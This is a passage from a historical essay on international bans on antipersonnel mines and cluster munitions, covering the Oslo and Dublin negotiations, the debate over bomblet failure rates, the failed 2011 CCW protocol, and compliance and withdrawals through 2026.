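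The proposed exception would have covered forces serving under a UN command that had concluded an armistice, which applied only to Korea. President Clinton said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced an army of a million only 27 miles from Seoul, and that mines would slow an attack while reinforcements arrived. He added that the mines lay along a border zone with no villages, so they were not part of the humanitarian problem.

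Korea also nearly met the conditions under which the Pentagon's own report had found the mines valuable, because an attack there might involve large numbers of infantry. But Chinese infantry had crossed minefields there in the early 1950s, and the retired commanders who signed the April 1996 letter thought the United States could do without the mines.

The other delegations discussed the exception at length and rejected it. Venezuela also wanted to keep the right to use mines when its security or territory was under serious threat. If the conference had granted an exception because one country had a dangerous border, it would have struggled to refuse others.

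#### Mixed mine systems

American aircraft could scatter anti-tank mines together with small antipersonnel mines that stopped enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines by hand. Both kinds destroyed or deactivated themselves after a set time. The treaty was going to allow anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which set off an explosion when someone tampers with the mine. Clinton complained that it would permit other countries' anti-tank systems while banning the American one. This was perhaps his strongest argument, since both designs could kill a soldier trying to remove the mine, and many of the European mines had no timer.

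American negotiators proposed treating an antipersonnel mine as an anti-handling device if it was "near" an anti-tank mine. Other delegates asked how near, and one compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". They also had a substantive reason to refuse, because an anti-handling device should explode only if someone disturbs the mine it protects, while a separate antipersonnel mine can kill a passer-by who never touches the anti-tank mine.

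#### A nine-year delay

The United States also wanted time to develop alternatives, until 2006 for Korea. The CCW's members had just accepted a nine-year delay for parts of Amended Protocol II, and the draft treaty gave states ten years to clear their minefields. Japan favored a grace period too. Late in the conference, the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except a long deferral.

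Delegates considered a transition period open to all states, but the Americans thought the proposed version did not go far enough, and the delegates dropped it. The ICBL and the states most committed to a ban had denounced a long deferral. Such a deferral would let armies keep laying new mines, whereas time to clear old ones reduces the danger to civilians.

#### Withdrawal in wartime

The last demand was a right to leave the treaty if attacked. Otherwise, a country invaded by an army that used mines would have to fight without them. Many arms control treaties let a state withdraw at short notice when its supreme interests are at stake, and Austria's first draft had allowed this on 90 days' notice.

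A rule that a state can abandon when war begins gives civilians little protection, because armies lay mines in wartime. The final text of the 1997 treaty lets a state withdraw on six months' notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over. Several European states have withdrawn under this provision since 2025.

#### Why the majority refused

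The voting rules put the United States at a disadvantage. In the CCW a single state could block a stronger text, but at Oslo a state that wanted to weaken the text needed a two-thirds majority. African states made up about a third of the participants, and several, including Angola and Mozambique, had some of the worst mine problems in the world. With a few allies they could defeat any amendment. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, judged where the majority stood and never had to call a vote.

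Delegates also doubted that concessions would gain much. They expected Russia and China to refuse any clear ban, so a weaker text would bring in only the United States. Because the treaty barred reservations, most exceptions for the United States would have had to go into the main text, where other countries could use them too. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American demands, but the majority preferred a clear ban, even if fewer states joined.

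The United States withdrew its proposals, and the conference adopted the treaty on September 18. Clinton promised to develop alternatives to the mines by 2003 for use outside Korea and by 2006 for Korea. The United States never joined the treaty, but *Entrapping Gulliver*, a study of American policy on mines, argues that campaigners pressed later governments for further concessions by pointing to the gap between such promises and American practice.

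Maslen and Herby count 121 governments that signed the mine ban treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, and Kirkey counts 122. Friesen's figure of 126 is too high for that date, since Maslen and Herby record only 124 signatures by April 1998.

Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Turkey, Finland and both Koreas did not sign the treaty. Most of them had a land border with a rival or a much stronger neighbor. The campaign had reached them too, so the stigma that Price describes seems to have worked best on states with no pressing need for mines. It still had some effect on the others. Russia and Singapore, for example, had announced limits on their mine exports.

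### What the treaty requires

The Mine Ban Convention bans antipersonnel mines and requires parties to remove those already in the ground. Negotiators lengthened most of the deadlines in Austria's first draft so that heavily mined countries could join without immediately breaking the treaty, but they tightened the definition and the rules on withdrawal.

| Subject | First Austrian draft, 1996 | Treaty adopted at Oslo, 1997 |
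|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mine | "Primarily designed" for a person to set off | "Designed" for a person to set off |
| Destroying stockpiles | One year, with one more year possible | Four years |
| Clearing mined areas | Five years, with two more possible | Ten years, with renewable extensions of up to ten years each |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice if supreme interests are at stake | Six months' notice, with no effect during an armed conflict |
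| Reservations | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The Pentagon objected to dropping "primarily" from the definition. Its lawyers thought the wider definition could cover 35 American weapon systems, including some that had nothing to do with landmines. The final text reduces that risk by defining mines as munitions designed to lie under, on or near the ground or another surface until a person or vehicle sets them off, which excludes ordinary shells that explode on impact.

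Parties to the treaty must fence and mark mined areas until they have cleared them, and those that can afford it must help others clear mines and care for victims. The treaty lets parties keep some mines for training deminers, which several governments understood to mean one or two thousand each.

Delegates disagreed most about verification. Germany wanted inspections similar to those in disarmament treaties, while Mexico considered them impractical and out of place in a humanitarian agreement. A diplomat who had stayed away from the Oslo negotiations pointed out that mines are easy to make, hide and smuggle. But cheating mattered less than it would with nuclear weapons, because a few hundred hidden mines would not give a country a decisive advantage.

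The compromise on verification relies mainly on annual reports that governments write about themselves. If one party doubts another's compliance, a majority of parties can send a fact-finding mission for up to 14 days. The ICRC had urged governments not to let the question hold up the ban, arguing that states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no verification.

The United States and Britain did not want the treaty's preamble to suggest that antipersonnel mines were indiscriminate by nature, since both had argued in the CCW talks that an army could use them responsibly. They lost, and the preamble cites both the principle of distinction and the rule against unnecessary suffering as grounds for the ban.

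### Why anti-vehicle mines stayed legal

Like antipersonnel mines, anti-vehicle mines (often called anti-tank mines) are set off by the victim and can remain live after a war ends. They hold two to nine kilograms of explosive and usually need a pressure of 100 to 300 kilograms to detonate, so a person on foot will not normally set one off, but a tractor or a bus can. In 1993 a trailer carrying 18 people hit an anti-tank mine in Mozambique, and everyone aboard died.

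The treaty does not cover anti-tank mines. Wurst reports that many governments supporting the process would have abandoned it if the draft had included them. In its study, the ICRC had found antipersonnel mines to be of doubtful value but accepted that anti-tank mines were useful, because they slow the tanks and other vehicles that modern armies depend on. It also noted that anti-tank mines cost more to scatter in large numbers and threatened villagers less directly.

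Antipersonnel mines were both less useful to armies and more harmful to civilians than anti-vehicle mines, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed to the ban. But campaigners also objected to anti-vehicle mines, which Stephen Goose of the US Campaign to Ban Landmines called "the functional equivalent" of antipersonnel mines. Including them risked losing the support of governments, which suggests that military value limited what the treaty could cover.

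The exemption also covers anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, some of which are so sensitive that a light touch can set them off. At Oslo, the conference accepted Britain's proposal that the device must respond to an attempt to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it. Several states took this wording to mean that a mine that explodes when someone innocently brushes against it counts as an antipersonnel mine and is therefore banned. The conference did not adopt Norway's proposal for a clearer exemption for anti-vehicle mines.

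Anti-vehicle mines remained under Amended Protocol II, which restricts their use but does not ban them. The protocol requires only antipersonnel mines to be detectable.

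## The ban on cluster munitions, 2003–2011

In May 2008, 107 governments adopted a treaty that bans almost every type of cluster munition, even though many armies had these weapons in service and the United States, Britain and Israel had all used them in recent wars. The Mine Ban Convention, by contrast, had left anti-vehicle mines lawful because many governments refused to give them up. The cluster munitions treaty was negotiated in a stand-alone process modeled on the one for mines, and the United States, Russia and China did not take part.

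### How the weapon works

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and releases explosive charges called submunitions or bomblets. A typical artillery bomblet weighs about 300 grams. A ribbon steadies it as it falls, and it explodes on impact, throwing out fragments that kill people and firing a jet of metal downward to pierce armor. The 49 bomblets from one shell can cover about three hectares.

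Armies valued this spread because they did not have to hit a target exactly. Gunners could stop a moving column of trucks by hitting the area it was driving through. Watts adds that one cluster munition can cover as much ground as dozens of ordinary ones, so an air force needs fewer flights over enemy defenses. Pilots could also attack anti-aircraft guns without flying low over them. *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), from the Geneva demining center GICHD, links the weak Iraqi resistance in the 1991 ground war largely to the cluster strikes that came before it.

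The same spread endangers civilians during an attack. In 1999 a Russian cluster strike on a market in Grozny killed 137 people. Bomblets that fail to explode, known as duds, keep killing people after the attack. American aircraft dropped more than 260 million bomblets on Laos during the wars in Indochina. The country's clearance programme assumes that 30 percent failed, which would have left about 78 million duds.

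In Kosovo in 1999, NATO's bomblets killed or injured at least 75 civilians during the attacks and more than 150 later. Many were children, who pick up bomblets because they are small and look like toys. The ICRC found that people killed or injured by bomblets there were 4.9 times as likely to be under 14 as those killed or injured by antipersonnel mines.

### Duds in tests and in war

Manufacturers added a self-destruct mechanism meant to blow up any bomblet that did not explode on impact. Experts widely considered the Israeli M85 the most reliable bomblet of this kind, and many of the governments that stocked it said fewer than 1 percent failed. If that was true, states could ban the older bomblets and keep the new ones.

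*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) checked the claim in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the bomblet in 2006. King was a former British bomb disposal officer, Dullum worked for Norway's defense research establishment, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines. At the three sites where they had enough evidence to calculate a rate, 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent of the bomblets had failed.

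In Iraq in 2003, British artillery fired 2,098 shells, mostly around Basra. Each carried 49 M85 bomblets, for a total of 102,802. Commanders assumed that 0.74 percent of the bomblets would fail, or about one dud for every three shells. At the failure rate found in Lebanon, each shell would have left about five.

| Failure rate | Basis | Duds per 100 shells | Duds from all 2,098 shells |
|---|---|---|---|
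| 0.74% | British planning assumption | 36 | About 760 |
| 4–8% | A bomb disposal expert's recollection of two to four duds per shell near Basra | 200–400 | About 4,200–8,400 |
| 10% | Approximate rate at the sites in Lebanon | 490 | About 10,300 |

Even a 1 percent failure rate leaves many duds when an army fires enough bomblets. At that rate, one salvo of twelve American rockets, which releases 7,728 bomblets, would leave about 77 duds. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), issued with a new edition of the M85 study after Lithuania left the treaty, compares two versions of an American missile. At a 10 percent failure rate, 500 missiles with a single warhead would leave 50 duds, while 500 carrying 950 bomblets each would leave 47,500.

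The M85's self-destruct mechanism was not an independent backup, because the bomblet has to arm itself before either the impact fuze or the self-destruct fuze can work. If the two fuzes were independent and each failed one time in ten, only one bomblet in a hundred would remain unexploded. But bomblets collide as they leave the shell, and a fast-spinning shell can damage their parts. A bomblet that fails to arm will neither explode on impact nor self-destruct. Tests rarely revealed this problem because testers fired at hard ground, where the impact fuze usually worked and the backup was seldom needed.

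Some manufacturers counted only "hazardous" duds, meaning armed ones, and gave a rate of 0.06 percent for the M85. Norwegian People's Aid describes an experiment in which testers put unarmed duds into concrete mixers to imitate rough handling, and 19.4 percent of the M85s exploded.

The Lebanese evidence has limits. The researchers found their sites through reports of unexploded bomblets, so they would have missed places where every bomblet had worked. Norway's government, which led the campaign for a treaty, paid for the study. But the researchers also left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered the failure rate they measured, and the hard ground in Lebanon made bomblets more likely to explode on impact.

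A failure rate below 1 percent is very hard to reconcile with what they found. At another site, at least 20 duds lay within an area of 50 by 50 meters. At a 1 percent failure rate, Israel would have had to hit that spot with about 40 shells to leave that many duds, and there was no sign of such a bombardment. The M85 failed less often than older American bomblets, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the self-destruct mechanism.

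### Protocol V and the war in Lebanon

Sweden and six other countries had proposed a ban on cluster warheads in 1974, but the proposal failed. When the CCW's members returned to the problem of duds, they chose to regulate the clearance of unexploded munitions in general. In November 2003 they adopted Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war.

Protocol V requires whoever controls an area after the fighting to mark and clear it. Armed forces must also record what they fired and where, as far as practicable, and share the information with those clearing the area. The duties cover ordinary shells and bombs as well as bomblets, but they do not stop an army from using any of them. Protocol V therefore helped clearance teams but did not reduce the number of duds a war would leave. According to Watts, states rejected a proposal to ban cluster attacks on military targets among civilians, although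 they had accepted a similar rule for air-dropped incendiaries in 1980.

Israel fired bomblets into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in July and August 2006. It never disclosed how many, and estimates range from about two million to 4.6 million. The British group Landmine Action found that 60 percent of the strikes it studied were centered within 500 meters of the middle of a residential area. The UN-backed clearance center in southern Lebanon estimated that perhaps a million bomblets had failed to explode. By December 2008, clearance teams had destroyed 153,755 of them.

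Protocol V took effect on November 12, 2006, during a conference in Geneva to review the CCW. At that conference, 26 states proposed negotiating a binding agreement on cluster munitions. *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, by the British campaign group Article 36, puts the number of sponsors at 27 and reports that the United States blocked the proposal with British support. The members agreed only to more expert discussions. On the last day, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a separate conference in Oslo.

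### From Oslo to Dublin

Forty-nine states came to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The 46 included Britain, France and Germany, all of which had used or produced the weapon. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) describes a core group that ran the talks: Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. They worked closely with the ICRC, UN agencies and the Cluster Munition Coalition, a network of campaign groups.

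The Oslo process soon changed what the United States wanted from the CCW. In June 2007 American officials said they would support negotiations there, though not a ban. That November the CCW's members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" balancing military and humanitarian considerations, which did not commit them to a treaty. Russia said it saw no need for new rules. By January 2008 a one-page draft definition of cluster munitions contained 40 sets of square brackets, which mark disputed words.

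The CCW talks in Geneva gave American allies an alternative if the Oslo process produced terms they found too strict. But the talks moved slowly, which weakened the allies' case for waiting. Attendance at the Oslo process meetings also grew, from 68 states in Lima in May 2007 to 138 in Vienna that December. Many of the newcomers were developing countries that had suffered cluster attacks or feared them, and they had less interest in keeping the weapon.

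The participants divided into two loose groups. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Canada and others, which called themselves "like-minded", wanted exceptions for some weapons and protection for joint operations with the United States. Several also wanted a transition period during which they could keep using banned types. A larger group that included Lebanon, Indonesia and Costa Rica wanted no exceptions, and the organizers nicknamed them the "teetotallers".

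At Wellington in February 2008, the like-minded states tried to write their proposals into the draft. Don MacKay, the New Zealand diplomat who chaired the meeting, refused and put the proposals in a separate compendium. His decision mattered because the draft would be the starting point at the final conference in Dublin, where a two-thirds vote could settle disputes, as in the talks on mines.

### Which weapons to exclude

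The governments that met in Oslo promised to ban cluster munitions that caused "unacceptable harm," which let each one argue that the harm from its own weapons was acceptable. The draft for the Vienna meeting dropped the phrase and treated all cluster munitions as banned, with three blank spaces for exclusions. Delegates filled two of them with harmless items such as flares and smoke. Any government that wanted to keep an explosive type had to justify it under the third.

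At Vienna, Britain, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands argued that accurate and reliable types should stay lawful. King and his colleagues presented their M85 findings at the same meeting. Borrie, who followed the talks closely, reports that the presentation made a strong impression. The findings made it hard to defend a partial ban based on self-destruct mechanisms or failure rates. A 1 percent limit on failure rates would also have been hard to enforce, because the M85 had seemed to meet it in tests.

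MacKay led the talks on the definition at Dublin and questioned each delegation about the effects of the weapons it wanted to exempt. He often asked King for technical advice, so governments that favored self-destruct mechanisms had to make their case in front of someone who had helped write the main study against them. By the fourth day he had a text that based the exclusion on how a weapon was built and what it was designed to do, rather than on its measured failure rate.

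A munition must meet all five conditions to qualify for the final exclusion. The limit of nine submunitions caps the number of possible duds. The four-kilogram threshold rules out the small bomblets that armies pack into shells by the dozen, and the single-target requirement keeps the weapon from striking a whole area. The electronic self-destruct mechanism and the self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs down, are meant to reduce the danger from submunitions that fail to explode.

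The M85 shell meets none of the conditions for exclusion. It carries 49 bomblets of 292 grams each, which fall without seeking a target and have mechanical fuzes. The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, which use sensors to find individual vehicles, remain lawful. An American weapon with similar sensors and self-destruct features is banned because it carries 40 submunitions. The exclusion therefore exempts technology that some of the negotiating states owned and valued.

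In 2011 US Senators Jon Kyl and Richard Lugar called the treaty's criteria "arbitrary" and "unscientific", and defended a 1 percent failure rate as a better measure of humanitarian impact. They had a point about the exact numbers, since no evidence shows that nine submunitions are safe and ten are dangerous. But an inspector can count and weigh submunitions, whereas a failure rate depends on the ground, the age of the weapon and how the crew fires it. Limiting the number of submunitions also limits the number of duds when the technology fails. A shell with nine submunitions and a 10 percent failure rate would leave about one dud.

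But the evidence for the permitted weapons was thin. According to GICHD, armies had used sensor-fuzed submunitions in only one war, in Iraq in 2003, and the sensors had limited ability to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Delegates trusted the design anyway, partly because each weapon held so few submunitions that it could do only limited damage.

### Fighting alongside non-parties

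The treaty forbids parties to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it prohibits. This created a problem for America's allies. For example, a Canadian officer who helped to plan a joint operation might have broken Canadian law if American aircraft then dropped cluster bombs.

The United States did not attend the Dublin conference, but it had pressed its allies on this point for months. On the third day, Stephen Mull, a State Department official, said the draft would prevent American ships from joining disaster relief with states that ratified it, because most US units carried cluster munitions. Borrie reports that even officials from NATO countries found this claim puzzling. But the allies were genuinely concerned about prosecution, and a small group of delegations spent the first week working on the issue.

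The result was Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which lets parties "engage in military cooperation and operations" with states outside the treaty that might use the weapon. In return, a party must urge those states to join and make its best efforts to discourage them from using the weapon. A party still may not use, make or stockpile cluster munitions, or expressly request their use when it alone chooses the weapon. The Canadian officer could therefore help run the operation but could not ask for cluster bombs if Canada alone chose the weapons.

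American bases caused more trouble than joint operations. Britain was legally responsible for bases on its territory that the United States controlled in practice, including the one on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. The United States probably kept cluster munitions at many of them. Britain wanted an explicit right to "host" states that had the weapon, which many delegations saw as a way around the ban. The conference president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, dropped the reference to hosting, and Britain accepted his text.

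The treaty does not state whether a party may let an ally store cluster munitions on its soil. A government could argue that Article 21 forbids a party only "to itself stockpile" them, and critics could reply that hosting a stockpile is a form of assistance. The Cluster Munition Coalition asked for clearer limits on assistance, but Canada refused to reopen the text.

Watts calls the provision essential to the treaty's acceptance. The concession allowed allies of the United States to fight in wars where American forces might use cluster munitions, but it did not let any party keep the weapons.

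### Britain gives up its weapons

Britain was the most important state still undecided in the second week at Dublin. It had fired the M85 in Iraq, helped block the 2006 proposal and pushed hard for exceptions. Its delegation especially wanted to keep the M73, a bomblet that Apache helicopters fired in rockets.

The British government faced growing pressure at home. On May 19, the day the conference opened, *The Times* published a letter from several retired generals who wanted Britain to give up its remaining cluster munitions. Two days later, Prime Minister Gordon Brown's office said he had asked the defense ministry to reassess them. On May 28, Brown announced that Britain would back a complete ban, even though it covered weapons British forces still had in service.

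The generals' letter made it easier for Brown to reject the case for keeping the M73, and the study of the M85 had already weakened the case for keeping that bomblet. The compromise on joint operations also made the decision easier, because Britain had accepted it the evening before and knew that joining the treaty would not prevent its forces from working with the Americans. Ireland believed it could get a treaty without Britain, but feared that other American allies with stockpiles would then stay out.

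O'Ceallaigh presented a complete text that day and resisted all further changes except one. Lebanon insisted that the treaty "strongly" encourage states that had used cluster munitions to help clear them. Britain had opposed the wording, but the government in London agreed within two minutes when O'Ceallaigh asked. The conference adopted the treaty on May 30 without a vote. It allowed no transition period for continued use.

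States gave up far more by banning cluster munitions than they had by banning blinding lasers. France withdrew its Ogre shell, whose 63 bomblets all had self-destruct mechanisms (Borrie, *Unacceptable Harm*, 2009). By 2011 Britain had destroyed half of its 39 million submunitions and Germany half of its 67 million, according to Article 36's *Anti-cluster bomb norm shows strength at UN talks*. But the wealthier armies could replace some of what they gave up with guided shells and the sensor-fuzed weapons that the treaty permits.

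### The protocol of 2011

The CCW talks continued after Dublin because the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan had not joined the ban. In November 2011 the CCW's members met in Geneva to consider a sixth protocol. According to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, the final draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones. States could have delayed some of the restrictions for 12 years.

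Supporters of the protocol argued that it was the only way to bind the countries with the largest stocks. The American delegate, Phillip Spector, said the 1980 cutoff alone would bar the use of more than two million weapons in the US stockpile. Eric Danon of France, which had joined the 2008 ban, estimated that the protocol would affect four to five times as many cluster munitions as that treaty alone. Pakistan objected that the cutoff was discriminatory.

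Norway, Austria and Mexico led the opposition, arguing that the draft would give legal approval to weapons that most states had just outlawed. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) adds that the draft would have been the first treaty of its kind to set a lower standard than an existing one on the same subject. Ireland had been willing to bind the countries outside the ban, but only through an agreement compatible with the ban (Oireachtas 2012).

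That July, the three leading opponents had offered a compromise text that did not define cluster munitions. According to the Arms Control Association, they said it was meant to be acceptable both to parties to the ban and to states that did not plan to join. The conference never seriously debated the text.

On the final afternoon the United States proposed deleting the draft's references to use, so that nobody could read them as permission. According to the CCW Fourth Review Conference's *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011), after a break of less than an hour Costa Rica, speaking for 50 states including itself, declared that there was no consensus. It complained that the new version would not restrict any form of use. When the president asked whether any party opposed adoption, the delegate from Honduras replied that 50 countries had just done so.

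The opponents had objected first to rules that implied permission to use the weapon and then to the absence of rules on use. These objections were consistent only if the opponents would settle for nothing less than a ban on using the modern types, which the major users would not accept. Poland complained that the 50 opponents were not even a majority, but the consensus rule allowed a minority to block the treaty. Supporters of a ban were now blocking a weaker treaty with a rule that military powers had often used to stop bans.

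#### Protecting the ban

The protocol would not have changed the legal duties of states that had joined the 2008 treaty. Danon argued that it would not make cluster munitions legitimate either, just as limiting pollution does not mean approving of pollution below the limit. The comparison is weak because the 2008 treaty depended on stigma to influence states outside it. A government under pressure to join that treaty could have pointed to the new protocol and said it was already following international law.

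The 1980 cutoff was also a poor guide to how dangerous a weapon was. Danon said it was meant to remove weapons that could not destroy or neutralize themselves. But a ban on pre-1980 weapons would not have covered the M85 bomblets that researchers saw in Lebanon. These dated from 1990, and roughly a tenth had failed even though they had self-destruct mechanisms.

#### The cost of blocking it

The war in Lebanon suggests that armies might still have used the older weapons covered by the draft protocol's ban, although some opponents dismissed the ban as worthless because they thought such use unlikely. Israel had fired bomblets of a Vietnam-era type there only five years earlier, and many had failed to explode. Russia also said that complying with the protocol would cost billions of dollars, which suggests that the draft required more than disposing of a few obsolete shells.

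Australia, which supported the 2008 ban, thought the two agreements could have coexisted. *Statement by Ambassador Sujata Mehta* (Mehta, 2011) expressed India's disappointment at the failure to agree on a protocol. Switzerland also wanted a protocol but judged that the benefits of this one did not outweigh its weak protection for civilians and the damage it might do to the law of war.

Blocking the protocol probably protected the ban from a weaker rival, but it left the largest users with no treaty limits specific to cluster munitions. They remained subject to the general law of war, and to Protocol V if they had joined it. The United States said it would keep its 2008 policy, which ruled out using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent after 2018. That policy relied on the kind of test results that the M85 study had called into question, and a later administration could change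 it unilaterally. Article 36's *CCW Review Conference ends with rejection of US-backed proposal for Protocol* reports that the CCW did not agree to any further work on the weapon.

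## Whether the bans have held, 1997–2026

No party to the 2008 cluster munitions treaty is confirmed to have used the weapon since joining. The Mine Ban Convention has a slightly worse record, and five European states have recently left it because they want antipersonnel mines again. No state has left Protocol III, which only limits how armies use incendiary weapons, but forces have repeatedly fired or dropped them on towns.

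### Blinding lasers and dazzlers

No army is confirmed to have used a laser designed to blind people since states adopted Protocol IV in 1995. China joined the protocol in 1998 and seems to have stopped making the ZM-87 around 2000.

Armies turned instead to dazzlers, which the protocol permits. These are lasers that briefly overwhelm a person's sight. American troops in Iraq shone them at drivers who approached checkpoints too fast, as a warning before opening fire. In 2018 the United States accused China of injuring the eyes of two American airmen with a laser near the Chinese base in Djibouti. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a laser. China denied wrongdoing both times.

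Neither incident clearly violated Protocol IV, because the reported injuries were minor or temporary and the ban covers only lasers designed to blind permanently. But a dazzling laser can blind at close range, and outsiders can rarely tell what its designers intended.

The record of compliance with the blinding laser protocol is good, but it is weak evidence that the protocol restrains anyone. Armies had found little use for these weapons before 1995, and nobody inspects their stockpiles.

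### Mines since 1997

Parties to the Mine Ban Convention have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines. More than 50 countries once made them, but by 2024 only about a dozen, all outside the treaty, still did so or reserved the right to.

Casualties have been rising again. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), the research arm of the campaigns behind the two treaties, recorded 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2024. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 for 2025, 84 percent of them civilians. Myanmar had the most, with 1,891, because both the army and its opponents lay mines widely. Syria had 1,602, over 50 percent more than the year before, as people returned to mined land after the fall of the Assad government. Neither country has joined the mine ban treaty.

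The total is still far below the ICRC's 1996 estimate of about 2,000 casualties a month, partly because the Monitor counts only recorded cases and misses many others.

The United States offers the best evidence that the ban changed behavior outside its membership. It never joined, but the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* notes that it stopped producing antipersonnel mines, exported none until 2024, and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. American forces fought long wars in those years, but they were mostly patrolling territory they already held, where their own soldiers would have been among the people most likely to step on a mine.

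The latest monitoring found new landmine use by other states outside the treaty: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, laid mines in at least 13 countries in 2024 and the first half of 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

A few parties have broken the ban or face accusations that they did. Yemen admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid mines in 2011. Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile and still had about 3.3 million mines when Russia invaded in 2022. Ukraine has been investigating reports that its forces scattered some around the city of Izium that year, while Russia occupied the city. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying mines along their border in 2025, which Cambodia denies.

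Mine clearance is also behind schedule. Parties had hoped to finish by 2025, but when Oman finished that year, it was the first to do so since 2020 (UN News, 2025).

### Cluster munitions since 2008

Forty-two parties to the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million weapons containing 179 million submunitions. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a summary of the campaign's annual survey, also reports that only six parties keep any live ones for research and training. Germany has the most, with 50.

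Eighteen countries have stopped making cluster munitions, and all of them except Argentina have joined the treaty, according to UN News (2025). Another 18, none of which have joined, still make them or reserve the right to. The 2026 survey found signs of new production in nine of those 18, including Russia, China, Israel, South Korea and Poland.

Britain and France, both parties to the ban on cluster munitions, used none when they bombed Libya in 2011 or when they later attacked the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. But they controlled the air and had plenty of guided bombs, so these wars did not show what a party would do if it were losing. In May 2026 someone used cluster munitions in the north of Mali, which is also a party, but researchers could not establish who.

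Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, nearly 240 percent more than the year before, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026). Of these casualties, 927 were in Ukraine. Attacks caused most of the casualties, and duds left behind caused 117.

Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) lists five governments that used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, none of which is a party to the treaty. Russia, Ukraine and Myanmar kept using them, Iran fired them into Israel, and Thailand used them in Cambodia.

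Campaigners argue that the stigma reaches non-parties too. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) notes that Israel and Cambodia, both outside the treaty, protested when they believed others had used cluster munitions against them. But a government gives up little by complaining about an enemy's weapon. According to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. In September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States.

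Votes at the United Nations are slightly better evidence. In December 2025, 138 states backed the General Assembly's annual resolution in support of the treaty, including 25 that have not joined it. Only Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, the United States for the first time since the annual votes began in 2015.

### Supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions

Russia used cluster munitions in Ukraine from the first day of the 2022 invasion, when a missile carrying them struck outside a hospital in Vuhledar and killed four civilians. Ukraine used them as well.

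In July 2023 the United States began supplying Ukraine with artillery shells that release bomblets, mainly because of a shortage of ordinary shells. Ukrinform's *Pentagon announces new assistance package to Ukraine containing cluster munitions* reports the announcement by Colin Kahl, the undersecretary of defense for policy. American officials said that no more than 2.35 percent of the bomblets would fail, a figure based on the kind of testing that had misled governments about the M85. That rate still exceeded the 1 percent limit in the 2008 American policy, which the Pentagon had dropped in 2017. Ukraine promised not to fire the shells into cities and to record where it used them.

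Britain, Canada and Spain restated their opposition to the weapon, as the treaty requires of parties, but the deliveries went ahead.

A larger transfer may follow. In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress that Turkey wanted to sell Ukraine American-made cluster munitions from its own stocks. The figures in Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye seeks to transfer US cluster munitions to Ukraine* (2026) add up to almost 50,000 rockets, missiles and shells containing about 10.2 million submunitions. If a tenth of the submunitions failed to explode, roughly the M85's failure rate in Lebanon, they would leave about a million duds. Most of the submunitions are older types than the M85, so the number could be higher.

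According to the notice, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Turkey wants to spend less on maintaining old equipment, and Ukraine already has "munitions of the same or essentially similar type". Turkey has never joined the treaty. It had long declared that it would not use or transfer cluster munitions (Bianet, *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US Congress records show*), but such a declaration is easier to abandon than a treaty.

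The plan could also involve Bulgaria, whose companies would help deliver the weapons. As a party to the treaty, Bulgaria has promised not to help anyone transfer them. Press reports describe a similar Greek plan to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, another party, but researchers could not confirm that the delivery took place.

### The states that left

In March 2025, Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, becoming the first state to withdraw from either that treaty or the Mine Ban Convention. Lithuania and four other states then left the Mine Ban Convention.

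| State | Treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | September 6, 2024 | March 6, 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mine Ban Convention | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Convention | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | Mine Ban Convention | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

All five governments pointed to the threat from Russia, which has joined neither treaty and has used both weapons in Ukraine. Lithuania argued that it should not give up a weapon its likely enemy would use. Only Lithuania could leave the cluster munitions treaty, because the other four had never joined it.

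The cluster munitions treaty has nearly the same withdrawal clause as the Mine Ban Convention. A state must give six months' notice and cannot leave during a war. The wartime rule protects civilians once fighting has begun, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave before the war starts.

#### Ukraine's suspension

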